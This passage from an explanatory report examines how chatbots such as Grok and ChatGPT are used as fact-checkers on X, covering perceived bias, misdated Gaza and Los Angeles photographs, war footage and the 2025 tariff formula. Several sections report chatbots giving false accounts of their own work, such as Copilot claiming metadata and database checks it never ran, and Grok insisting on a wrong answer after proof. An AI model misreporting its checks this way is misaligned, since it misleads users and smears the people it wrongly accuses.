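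In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up the belief entirely was 34.4% in the control group and 22.1% after the stronger warning. The general warning made no detectable difference. People seem not to mind that a chatbot might be biased in some unspecified way, but they seem to become harder to persuade when they think it's biased against their own side.

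Most of the persuasive effect remained after the warning, which suggests that perceived neutrality is one cause of it but probably not the main one. The 28% reduction could be an underestimate, because a short message won't have convinced everybody that ChatGPT was biased against them. Between 76% and 80% of participants correctly recalled afterwards whether they had read about a bias and which one, but some may have remembered the warning without believing it.

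The warned participants wrote more and argued harder than the control group. This is more consistent with people defending their side against ChatGPT as an opponent than with people simply discounting it as an unreliable source.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand's experiment had similar results on X. Naming Grok as the author split reactions by party, but naming Perplexity did not. Grok's image as a conservative alternative to other chatbots and its association with Elon Musk probably explain the difference. Someone trying to convince a politically mixed audience may therefore do better citing a chatbot that few people have opinions about, even if its answer is no more accurate.

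He and colleagues built two chatbots with deliberate political slants. One could search only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Participants saw examples of the outlets in advance, and the chatbots marked each cited source in blue or red. Most participants recognised which way a chatbot leaned. When they could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

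Participants who used the opposing side's chatbot moved almost as far as those who used their own side's. The clearest exception was for accurate headlines that were politically unwelcome to participants. A chatbot they saw as politically distant raised their trust in these headlines less than a more moderate chatbot did. The chatbot's politics made no significant difference for false headlines.

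He and colleagues suggest that the machine heuristic may explain why the slant mattered so little. But participants noticed the slant, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation if the heuristic means seeing machines as impartial. Perhaps participants thought the chatbots were partisan in tone but good at looking things up. People seem to treat human fact-checkers similarly. In the warning-label experiment that Glauser describes, labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by over 16% even among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

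Some of the remaining persuasion may come from the amount of evidence in a chatbot's answer. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which a chatbot told to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by about 8.3 percentage points. Telling it to present plenty of facts and evidence raised the shift to almost 11 points but made its answers somewhat less accurate. Flattery, which people don't look for in a judge, may also help. It was the tactic most strongly associated with success among the advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

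The neutrality explanation is a better fit for Republicans who distrust professional fact-checkers. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed Republicans a simulated feed with posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and analysed the behaviour of 1,209 people. Taken together, the fact-checking labels lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. AI labels reduced engagement most, and labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that people may have seen AI labels as less biased, but the experiment didn't measure this, and even the best label had a small effect.

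Political differences also seem small compared with the effect of the verdict. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants rated headlines that carried one of four ChatGPT labels, from accurate to inaccurate. The reported test statistics imply that the label accounted for about a third of the variation in perceived accuracy, and that differences in how political groups responded to the labels accounted for less than 1%. Like the headline experiments of He and colleagues, this one was about whether a news item was true. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people to give up one of their own beliefs about policy, and there the suspicion of bias reduced the chatbot's influence more.

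### Whether quoting Grok protects people from abuse

Using a chatbot to correct a false claim might spare people some insults even if nobody believes the chatbot, because opponents have less reason to insult a person who only passes on its verdict. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that disputed false claims on five topics, including vaccines, climate change and allegedly staged mass shootings. Half of the replies corrected the claim in the user's own words, and half called on Grok or quoted it. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who used their own words (72%) had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok.

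Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, even with only 100 replies. But users chose whether to involve Grok, and those who did may have been calmer to begin with, or may have been replying in threads with fewer hostile readers. A randomised experiment would roughly balance such differences between the two groups. Without randomisation, a researcher has to compare replies that match in tone, audience and so on, and ten replies of each kind per topic are far too few for that.

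The way Caramancion selected replies may also have created part of the gap. Asking Grok whether a claim was true counted as a correction, and a question gives less offence than a flat contradiction, whoever answers it. Caramancion also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Grok's automatic answer to a post that tags it could meet that condition, but Caramancion does not say whether it counted. If it did, many of the Grok corrections may have had no human reply, and so could not have drawn an insult. Insults aimed at Grok itself did not count as attacks.

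Caramancion says the data can't establish cause. A better study would randomly assign volunteers to post the same correction either in their own words or through Grok, and would count only replies from people. It would also need to ask readers whether they believed the correction, since an opponent who sends no insults may have stopped paying attention rather than been persuaded.

### Whether chatbots are neutral

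In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the US midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the models agreed in fewer than 10% of nearly 500 races. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

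The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) gives the underlying counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Each model answered three times for each of 479 races, or 1,437 times in all. GPT named a major-party candidate in 1,111 answers and chose the Democrat in 97.4% of them. Grok named one in 1,038 answers and chose the Republican in 91.7% of them. The percentages exclude the remaining answers, most of which were refusals.

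Convovo used the companies' developer interfaces, with web search on. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races. Both models still show a strong lean under some conditions, and a user who wants a partisan answer to share has reason to look for those conditions.

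A chatbot that favours a party in its voting advice may not do so in its fact-checks. As noted earlier, Grok's verdicts on X went against Republican-leaning accounts more often than Democratic-leaning ones. The right-leaning chatbot in He and colleagues' study labelled at least 80% of headlines correctly despite its instructions and restricted sources. Evidence that a chatbot favours a party is therefore a reason to check its factual verdicts, but not enough on its own to reject them.

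Readers can spot a slant when asked to look for one. In a 2025 study by scholars at Stanford and Dartmouth, cited by the opinion site Issues & Insights (2026), Republicans, Democrats and independents alike judged nearly all leading models to be left-leaning. When DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people about ChatGPT without prompting them first, most had no strong opinion about its politics, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it biased against them. More people will probably form an opinion as politicians accuse chatbots of bias more often.

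A chatbot's politics can also change between versions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July the same scripted questions about abortion, in the voice of a strongly liberal user. Grok took a position in only 23% of its answers in February and 29% in July, but the average position moved from 9.24 to 4.41 on the audit's scale. These averages are rough because they come from 34 and 44 answers. Even so, a screenshot from February would have been a poor guide to what Grok told a similar user in July.

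## Photographs wrongly called old or misplaced

Few fact-check requests on X ask whether a picture is genuine, but some of the best-documented chatbot errors concern pictures. People often pass off old photographs as new, so the accusation that a picture comes from another war is plausible. In the summer of 2025, X users repeatedly made this accusation about photographs that were only days old, and offered a chatbot's answer as proof.

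### The photograph of Mariam Dawwas

On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, who works for the news agency AFP, photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, who was severely underfed, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother told AFP that Mariam's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine. Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament who supports the Palestinian cause, posted the picture the next day.

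Users asked Grok where the photograph came from. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok identified the girl with complete confidence as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, photographed in October 2018. Grok also credited the picture to Tyler Hicks of the New York Times, according to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025). People shared the answer widely and accused Caron of spreading disinformation. Even if the 2018 date had been correct, it would not have been enough to support that accusation, because Caron could have made an honest mistake.

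Caron complained publicly that people were using Grok "as a judge of debates on X". Grok replied that its purpose was to seek the truth and invited him to send examples of its fake news. When he sent proof of the photograph's source, Grok answered that its first response had been correct and that the later references concerned "a different photo". Grok eventually acknowledged the error, but when users asked the next day, it again said the picture came from Yemen.

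Grok could relapse after admitting its error because persuading a chatbot in one conversation does not change the model. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that neither the training data nor the later tuning has changed. Grok's admission was also not good evidence that the picture came from Gaza, since chatbots also give way to users who are wrong. The good evidence was AFP's own record of who took the picture, where and when.

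AFP also asked about the photograph on Le Chat, a chatbot that the French company Mistral trains partly on AFP's articles. Le Chat placed it in Yemen too, so checking Grok's answer against Le Chat's would not have exposed the error.

### Senator Sanders and the other Gaza pictures

US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of an emaciated child to rebut Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's claim that there was no starvation in Gaza. A user asked Grok, "What year are these images from?" Grok answered 2016 and said they showed malnourished children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen. People repeated this answer under Sanders's post and copied it to Facebook. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) traced the photographs to Jehad Alshrafi, who photographed two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful for the Associated Press on 23 July 2025.

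Grok had already given the same false origin for another picture of Yazan, taken by al-Qattaa for AFP and printed on the front page of the French newspaper Libération. Readers accused the paper of manipulation. Helena Ferro Gouveia, a Portuguese commentator, made the same claim about a third picture of the boy, by a photographer for the Turkish agency Anadolu. She told the news agency Lusa that she had relied on a German journalist's post and that Grok had validated it (*Starvation in Gaza driving misinformation on social media, press*, 2025). She treated Grok as a second source, though it may only have been repeating the same rumour from X.

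Another Associated Press photograph shows a girl begging for food in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok described her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) quotes an answer giving the date as 10 August, while Dirga's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (2025) quotes one giving 11 August. The discrepancy was a reason to doubt both answers. After other users objected, Grok correctly identified the photograph on 28 July, but on 29 July it again said the photograph was from Iraq.

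The suspicion behind these questions was reasonable. Lusa found that a widely shared video of a "Gazan" baby too weak to cry came from a hospital in Pakistan. But Grok wrongly said that real Gaza pictures came from elsewhere, so its answers were not a reliable way to tell misplaced pictures from correctly labelled ones. DW reports that some users then argued that the hunger itself was exaggerated. One misdated photograph could not have shown that, and the World Health Organization had recorded 63 deaths from malnutrition in Gaza that July.

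### The National Guard in Los Angeles

A case from two months earlier involved ChatGPT as well as Grok. President Trump had sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests, and on 9 June 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle published two photographs of them asleep on crowded floors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reposted the photographs to accuse Trump of neglecting the troops.

One of the earliest replies asked why the pictures were so grainy and attached a screenshot of ChatGPT's analysis. According to that analysis, the picture belonged to a set titled "Afghanistan Evacuation" and showed troops at Kabul's airport. Its metadata (technical details stored with the image file) supposedly dated it to 19 August 2021, and DVIDS, an online archive of US military photographs, had supposedly published it on 22 August. Other users concluded that Newsom was attacking Trump with pictures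 from President Biden's withdrawal.

Grok agreed with them at first. beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse* quotes its statement that the photographs "likely originated from Afghanistan in 2021". When a user pointed to the Chronicle's report, Grok changed the location to "probably the U.S. Capitol" but still dated the photographs to 2021.

ChatGPT's answer was persuasive because it was precise, which also made it easy to test. Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, searched the archive by keyword and date and found neither picture. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) went through all 78 images that the archive published under "Afghanistan Evacuation" on 22 August 2021 and did not find them either. Both also ran reverse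 image searches, which found no copy older than 9 June 2025. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire". The woman who posted the screenshot did her own search, found the Chronicle's article and withdrew the suggestion.

Finding an earlier copy is a simple way to prove that a photograph is old. If a chatbot names an archive and a date but doesn't link to the picture, its answer is only a lead until somebody checks the archive.

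### Why chatbots misplace photographs

Reverse image search tools such as TinEye and Google's image search turn an image's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for images with matching fingerprints in a database. If a newspaper has printed the photograph, the search will usually find the page and its caption.

Chatbots mostly search for photographs using words. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real and what its location, date and source were. The models typically described the picture, searched the web for that description and refined the search as they went. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the location, date and photographer.

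Pictures of different events can fit the same description. ChatGPT attributed a photograph of a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco to the shelling of Ukraine, because "partially collapsed kitchen ceiling" describes both scenes. The Gaza errors look similar. "Emaciated girl, famine, war" fits Mariam Dawwas and Amal Hussain equally well. Dirga found that Reuters photographers did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl who was about the same age as the one in Gaza City and had similar features.

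This explains why the wrong captions sound right. The name, the year and the photographer can all be correct for a different picture. A sceptic who looks up Amal Hussain will find a real photograph from 2018, and will notice the mistake only by comparing it with Caron's.

Chatbots are also more likely to match a photograph to an old event than a new one, because their training data contains a great deal about past famines and nothing about a photograph taken yesterday. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test mistook Pope Leo XIV, who had become pope only that May, for one of his predecessors, and therefore got the date wrong too. CJR suggests that the models had been trained on far more pictures of earlier popes. Throughout the test, the chatbots did worse on dates than on places. Smaller, older models showed the same pattern on *M4FC* (2025), a fact-checking dataset, where their best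 scores were 45.0% on location and 30.3% on date.

Some captions are based on no evidence. Asked about a picture from an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot reported that it had read the file's metadata, searched three image databases and checked copyright records. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The file was a screenshot with no such metadata. ChatGPT probably invented its "metadata" for the sleeping troops too. Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dirga that Grok may be repeating fact-checkers' phrases without carrying out the checks. One of Grok's answers about the girl in Gaza cited "Reuters and multiple fact-checks" for the false date.

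Berry also pointed to an instruction in Grok's system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Diesbach thinks Grok reflects the politics of its owner, Elon Musk. Either could help explain why Grok was so slow to accept a news agency's account of its own photograph. But Le Chat and ChatGPT have different system prompts and owners, and they made the same type of error, so searching by description is the better general explanation.

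The method sometimes works. Shown a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity used a Spanish-looking licence plate, the architecture and the colour of the water to identify the right event, and then the right photographer. Grok noticed many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and chose Venice, Italy. The investigative group Bellingcat found some ChatGPT models better than Google Lens at working out where a picture was taken. This helps with unpublished pictures, which a reverse image search can't find. GPT-5, the newest model in the Tow Center's test, occasionally seemed to run a real image search. It did best of the seven models, getting all three details right a little over a quarter of the time.

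A failed search can also mislead. GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, partly because its "thorough reverse search" had not found the image at any news agency. Every chatbot in the test called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated. When a chatbot reports that it found no earlier copy of a photograph, the most likely reason may be that it searched badly, and a picture a few minutes old may not have been published before.

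### Contradictory answers in the war of June 2025

In disputes over video from the war between Israel and Iran, Grok's answers about the same item varied widely. DFRLab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, and used a language model to identify the nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verification.

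An AI-generated video with over 6.8 million views supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins. The man who posted it tagged Grok and challenged users to check the video with it. Grok's answer contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times and received 312 answers, which sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok's answers also listed "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" as text in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

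Before X displayed a Community Note on the post, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If each answer independently had a 31% chance of saying so, someone who asked three times would have had about a 67% chance (1 − 0.69³) of getting at least one such answer to show to others. The note appeared at about 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time. Grok began citing it within a minute and cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few answers still called the footage real.

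Accurate news reports didn't always help Grok identify fake footage. Asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it cited factual reports on the war from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and concluded that the footage was real. Iran had struck Tel Aviv, so such footage might exist, but the reports didn't show that this clip was authentic. Grok was consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, responding in over 170 answers that it could not verify the story.

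### The war of 2026

The same disputes arose again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing about 150 people according to the United Nations and more according to Iran. A viral post claimed that footage of the ruins came from the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) showed that the footage was genuine and noted that Grok had also wrongly linked it to Peshawar.

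Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. An Indian lawyer with a large following wrote that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, and more than 600,000 people viewed the post. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, used Google Maps to match the scene to Minab's cemetery. The lawyer's posts cited no chatbot. People made such accusations long before chatbots existed, but chatbots add an apparently independent source for them.

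Some doubts about the pictures from Minab were justified. Full Fact found that another widely shared burial image was AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot connect such cases with the "liar's dividend", a 2018 term for the advantage dishonest people gain when convincing fakes make real evidence easier to dismiss.

Grok had better material this time. ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, Factnameh, traced key footage to the school in Minab, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. ASL19 counted three mentions of Factnameh by Grok on 27 February, 147 on the 28th and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April the total was 560, in 17 languages. The count includes only answers that mention Factnameh, so it doesn't measure how often Grok was right about the war. It suggests that Grok will use a professional check when one exists, as it used the Community Note in 2025.

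### Whether newer models do better

In February 2026, Full Fact began systematically testing chatbots on claims it was fact-checking. Before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about the claim, such as a reader might ask, to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. They asked again after publication to see whether the answers had improved. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Many entries in their list name several models.

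| Model | Entries before publication (of 33) | Entries after publication (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models, did slightly better than the older two at first. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked in total, so readers cannot calculate error rates from these counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, both before and after the fact-check was online.

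Sixteen of the 33 early entries are fakes or fictional scenes that a chatbot accepted as real. In another ten, a chatbot assigned genuine pictures or footage to the wrong place, date or event. ChatGPT, for example, matched a fire in Glasgow to an Israeli broadcast of 26 October 2024 and a named street in Tel Aviv, much as Grok had matched Mariam Dawwas to a photograph from 2018. The market fire is the only entry in which a chatbot called real footage AI-generated. Fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims, so the test gave the models few chances to dismiss a genuine picture and wrong somebody like Caron. The low count therefore doesn't show that chatbots have nearly stopped making this mistake.

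OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts without the image files. The missing files could matter a great deal, since a model that can't open a picture can only rely on the text around it. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that its own website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. But by the time Google ran the retest, Full Fact had contacted it about the errors and published articles that Gemini could find online. The retest doesn't show how the newer Gemini would have answered in the first hours, when people were arguing about the pictures.

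Chatbots still disagreed about photographs in September 2026, when an altered picture of Trump's White House dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, circulated. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot answered that there was too little evidence to decide.

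## Screenshots said to show where the 2025 US tariff formula came from

President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025. Within a day, X users were sharing screenshots in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all recommended something close to the formula the White House seemed to have used. People offered these answers as evidence that US officials had asked a chatbot how to set the tariffs. The screenshots are reasonable evidence of what chatbots tend to suggest, but many of the people sharing them drew conclusions about what officials did without the further evidence that would require.

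### The formula

In the White House Rose Garden, Trump held up a board that listed the "tariffs charged to the USA" by each country, next to the tariff that the US would charge in return. The first figures did not match any known tariffs. That evening James Surowiecki, a financial journalist, worked out that each one was the US trade deficit with the country divided by US imports from it. The new US tariff was half of that, with a minimum of 10%.

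Cambodia's tariff is easy to reproduce from the 2024 trade figures in Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations*. The US sold Cambodia $321.6 million of goods and bought $12.7 billion.

Deficit: 12.70 − 0.32 = 12.38 (billion dollars)

Deficit divided by imports: 12.38 / 12.70 = 97%

Half of that: 49%

Trump's board showed 97% as Cambodia's supposed tariff, and 49% was the new American one.

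Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, objected on X that officials had "literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers", as Roberts (2025), in *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, reports. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published the method in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. Its aim is the tariff increase, Δτ, that would bring the deficit with a country to zero:

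Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m)

Here x is US exports to the country and m is US imports from it. The term φ is the share of a tariff that is passed on to import prices, and ε measures how strongly imports respond to those prices. Because higher prices reduce imports, ε is negative, so a deficit produces a positive tariff. USTR set the size of ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so they have no effect on the result, and the formula reduces to Surowiecki's division.

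Two economists at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, found that φ should have been 0.945 according to the research USTR cited. *Trump's tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations* (Confino, 2025) reports that this correction would cut Cambodia's tariff from 49% to 13%. The White House defended its figure by saying that shoppers respond to retail prices. USTR's two values cancel exactly, which suggests that somebody started with the simple division and chose values that preserved it. If so, the note explains little about the formula's origin, since its author could have received the division from a chatbot, a colleague or the president.

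### What people asked, and what they got

Rohit Krishnan, one of the first to post such answers, asked for "an easy way to calculate the tariffs" that would put the US on "even playing fields when it comes to trade deficit". The Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (2025) quotes ChatGPT's reply, which called the method "straightforward (if naïve)" and set each country's tariff at the US trade deficit with that country as a percentage of US imports from it. Jordan Fish, a cryptocurrency trader who posts as Cobie, used almost the same prompt and added "Set a minimum of ten percent." The White House had just announced a 10% minimum, so part of the match between the answer and the policy came from Fish's prompt.

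For *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's*, an article in The Verge, Preston tried the wording from X and a second question closer to the government's language. All four chatbots gave the same basic suggestion. Grok and Claude also proposed halving the result, much as the White House had done, which is striking because the quoted wording of the prompts doesn't ask for a discount.

Other answers matched the tariff formula less well than the people sharing them implied. The Claude answer that the Washington Examiner quotes and a ChatGPT answer that its poster introduced with the word "Confirmed" both divide the deficit by total trade (imports plus exports) instead of by imports alone. The two methods give similar results for a country that buys almost nothing from the US, such as Cambodia, but not for Indonesia. Surowiecki's figures for Indonesia were a deficit of $17.9 billion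 on imports of $28 billion, which gives the 64% on Trump's board. Dividing by total trade gives 47%, so checking the arithmetic for one such country would have shown that the formulas differed.

The chatbots' answers also included warnings. According to Tangermann, in *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*, ChatGPT's answer to Fish cautioned that the method ignored retaliation, supply chains and elasticities (the responses to price that USTR's Greek letters stand for). Grok's answer warned of retaliation and higher costs for American consumers. Gemini's warning was the sternest, with a full page on how the approach could backfire. Critics enjoyed pointing out that even the chatbots' answers included these warnings. The warnings don't help to establish where the formula came from, because they would be absent whether a hurried official had copied the formula from a chatbot or no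 official had used one.

Writers stated the claim more confidently as it spread. Preston wrote that nobody knew whether Trump's team had used AI, and Computing agreed. A day later Roberts, writing in Fortune, called it the "best guess so far". The economist Paul Krugman, in *Will Malignant Stupidity Kill the World Economy?*, wrote that the formula was "apparently what you get" from ChatGPT and other models. The Washington Examiner's writer began one passage by assuming the allegation was correct, and soon criticised the researchers "who apparently queried LLMs" for not checking the results. None of these writers had any evidence beyond the matching answers and the oddity of the policy.

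### What a match is worth

The value of the match as evidence depends on three probabilities, illustrated here with invented numbers. Before looking at the formula, a reader might give a 20% chance that officials got their method from a chatbot. The reader might also think officials had a 90% chance of arriving at this formula if they did, and a 30% chance if they worked without one.

Chatbot used, and this formula: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

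No chatbot, and this formula: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

Probability that a chatbot was used, given the formula: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) = 43%

The match has roughly doubled the probability that officials used a chatbot, but it is still more likely that they didn't. If officials working alone would have chosen the formula 60% of the time, the second line becomes 0.48 and the result falls to 27%. The table varies only that 60% and keeps the 20% and the 90% fixed.

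| Chance that officials would choose the formula without a chatbot | Resulting probability that they used one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row the formula is no evidence at all, because officials were equally likely to arrive at it either way.

The screenshots are evidence only about the 90%. They don't show what officials would have done unaided, and changing that estimate moves the answer from 82% to 20%. More screenshots can't make up for this. Even if every chatbot gave the formula every time, raising the 90% to 100%, the 43% would rise only to 45%.

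People nevertheless treated the agreement of four chatbots as especially damning. As with Grok and Perplexity, the chatbots' training data overlaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs* attributes the agreement to chatbots imitating what people often post online. If so, the idea was already circulating online, and officials could have found it there.

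The prompts are a bigger problem. Nobody outside the government knows what an official would have typed. A chatbot asked only how to set "reciprocal" tariffs might well have suggested matching the tariffs that each country charges. The White House policy instead rests on the strange premise that a fair tariff is whatever would eliminate the trade deficit with each country, and the prompts on X came close to stating that premise. Preston's second question went further and took the goal of "driving bilateral trade deficits to zero" from USTR's own text. A chatbot asked for an easy method based on trade deficits can do little except divide the deficit by something.

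A leading prompt also undermines the argument because the more completely its premise determines the formula, the more likely a person who holds that premise is to reach the formula without help. So a prompt that raises the 90% is also a reason to raise the 30%.

All the reported tests also came after the announcement, so a chatbot with web search could have repeated Surowiecki's explanation. In Computing's test, ChatGPT took trade figures from the statistics site Statista. An answer from a model running without search is better evidence, because the model's training had ended before the announcement. Readers can seldom tell from the screenshots whether the chatbot used search, or how many non-matching answers the posters left out. Repeating the test on a current model would be useless, since newer models were presumably trained on many articles about the formula.

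### Whether officials would have found it alone

ABC News (2025) quoted Oren Ziv, an economist at Michigan State University, as saying that 99% of trade economists had never seen such a formula. If that figure applied to the officials who set the tariffs, the chance of their choosing the formula unaided would be near the top of the table, where the case for a chatbot is strong. But those officials were not a random sample of trade economists.

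More than a decade before ChatGPT, *The Scaled Tariff*, a paper by Richman, Richman and Richman from about 2011, proposed a tariff on each country with a large trade surplus, set to raise revenue equal to half of the US deficit with that country. Its example was China in 2009. Half of a $219 billion deficit is $109.5 billion, and collecting that on $297 billion of imported goods takes a rate of 37%. The White House calculation is the same, except that the paper counts services in the deficit. Both include the halving that made the Grok and Claude answers look so telling. The paper also quotes a book by Peter Navarro, who by 2025 was Trump's senior adviser on trade.

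A blogger at Tree of Woe (2025), in *Balanced Trade*, noticed the resemblance and argued that the White House had taken its formula from the Richmans' 2014 book. The blogger wrote that Trump's executive order reads as if its writer had the book on the desk. Like the chatbot argument, this infers a source from a resemblance. Both explanations could be right if a chatbot had learned the method from the Richmans' work and passed it on.

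Reporting on the decision has pointed towards Navarro. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that staff at several agencies had spent weeks preparing options, many of them more sophisticated than the formula based on two numbers that Trump personally picked. The reporters could not establish who had proposed the formula, but noted that it was strikingly similar to a method Navarro had published during Trump's first term. The Irish Times' *How a man described as dumber than a sack of bricks* (2025) credits the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal with reporting that Navarro was behind the formula.

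The fullest account is *Regime Change*, a 2026 book by the New York Times reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan. According to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*, Trump distrusted USTR's data on foreign tariffs, told an aide to "Google it" instead, and settled the rates by working through the arithmetic with Navarro shortly before the announcement. The newspaper's summary doesn't mention a chatbot. Navarro or an assistant could still have consulted one, but they did not need to, since Trump dislikes trade deficits and Navarro had already published something similar to the formula. Given this, 60% looks like a better guess than 30% for the chance that officials would reach the formula without a chatbot, so the screenshots add little to whatever suspicion a reader started with.

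The official denial is only weak evidence that the formula did not come from a chatbot. On 6 April Margaret Brennan of CBS asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, why the list included islands inhabited only by penguins, and whether the government had used AI to generate it. He replied "No. No", according to The Hill's account of the interview, *Lutnick says Trump tariffs on uninhabited islands prevent other countries from using*. Lutnick was in a position to know, but he would probably have said the same if the answer were yes. Brennan's question was also about the list of countries, and a chatbot could have supplied the formula without compiling the list.

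Other officials made the denial less convincing by disagreeing about who came up with the formula. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) collected their statements. The White House first named the Council of Economic Advisers. The council's chairman said someone else in the administration had suggested the formula, the director of the National Economic Council pointed to USTR, and the treasury secretary denied involvement. These evasions are as consistent with embarrassment about a colleague's work as with embarrassment about using a chatbot.

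### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would be a record of an official's conversation with a chatbot, dated before Trump chose the formula, in which the formula appears in the answer and not in the prompt. A later conversation would show only that somebody had checked or written up a decision already made. Dated drafts of the menu of options would also help, because they would identify the office that first proposed the formula, and investigators could then question its staff under oath. Anyone could compare Navarro's first-term method with the 2025 formula without access to private records. If the division is the same, Navarro had it before ChatGPT existed.

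Without such records, a critic would need a more distinctive match than a division. Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, since two students can easily reach the same right answer independently. The unusual values of 4 and 0.25 would be a distinctive match if chatbots without web access had proposed them unprompted, but none of the answers quoted in these reports includes them. USTR's note spells one economist's name two ways, Soderbery and Soderberry, and its reference list omits the study it cites for the 0.25. Misspelling a name is more typical of a person in a hurry than of a language model, though this is weak evidence and concerns only the note.

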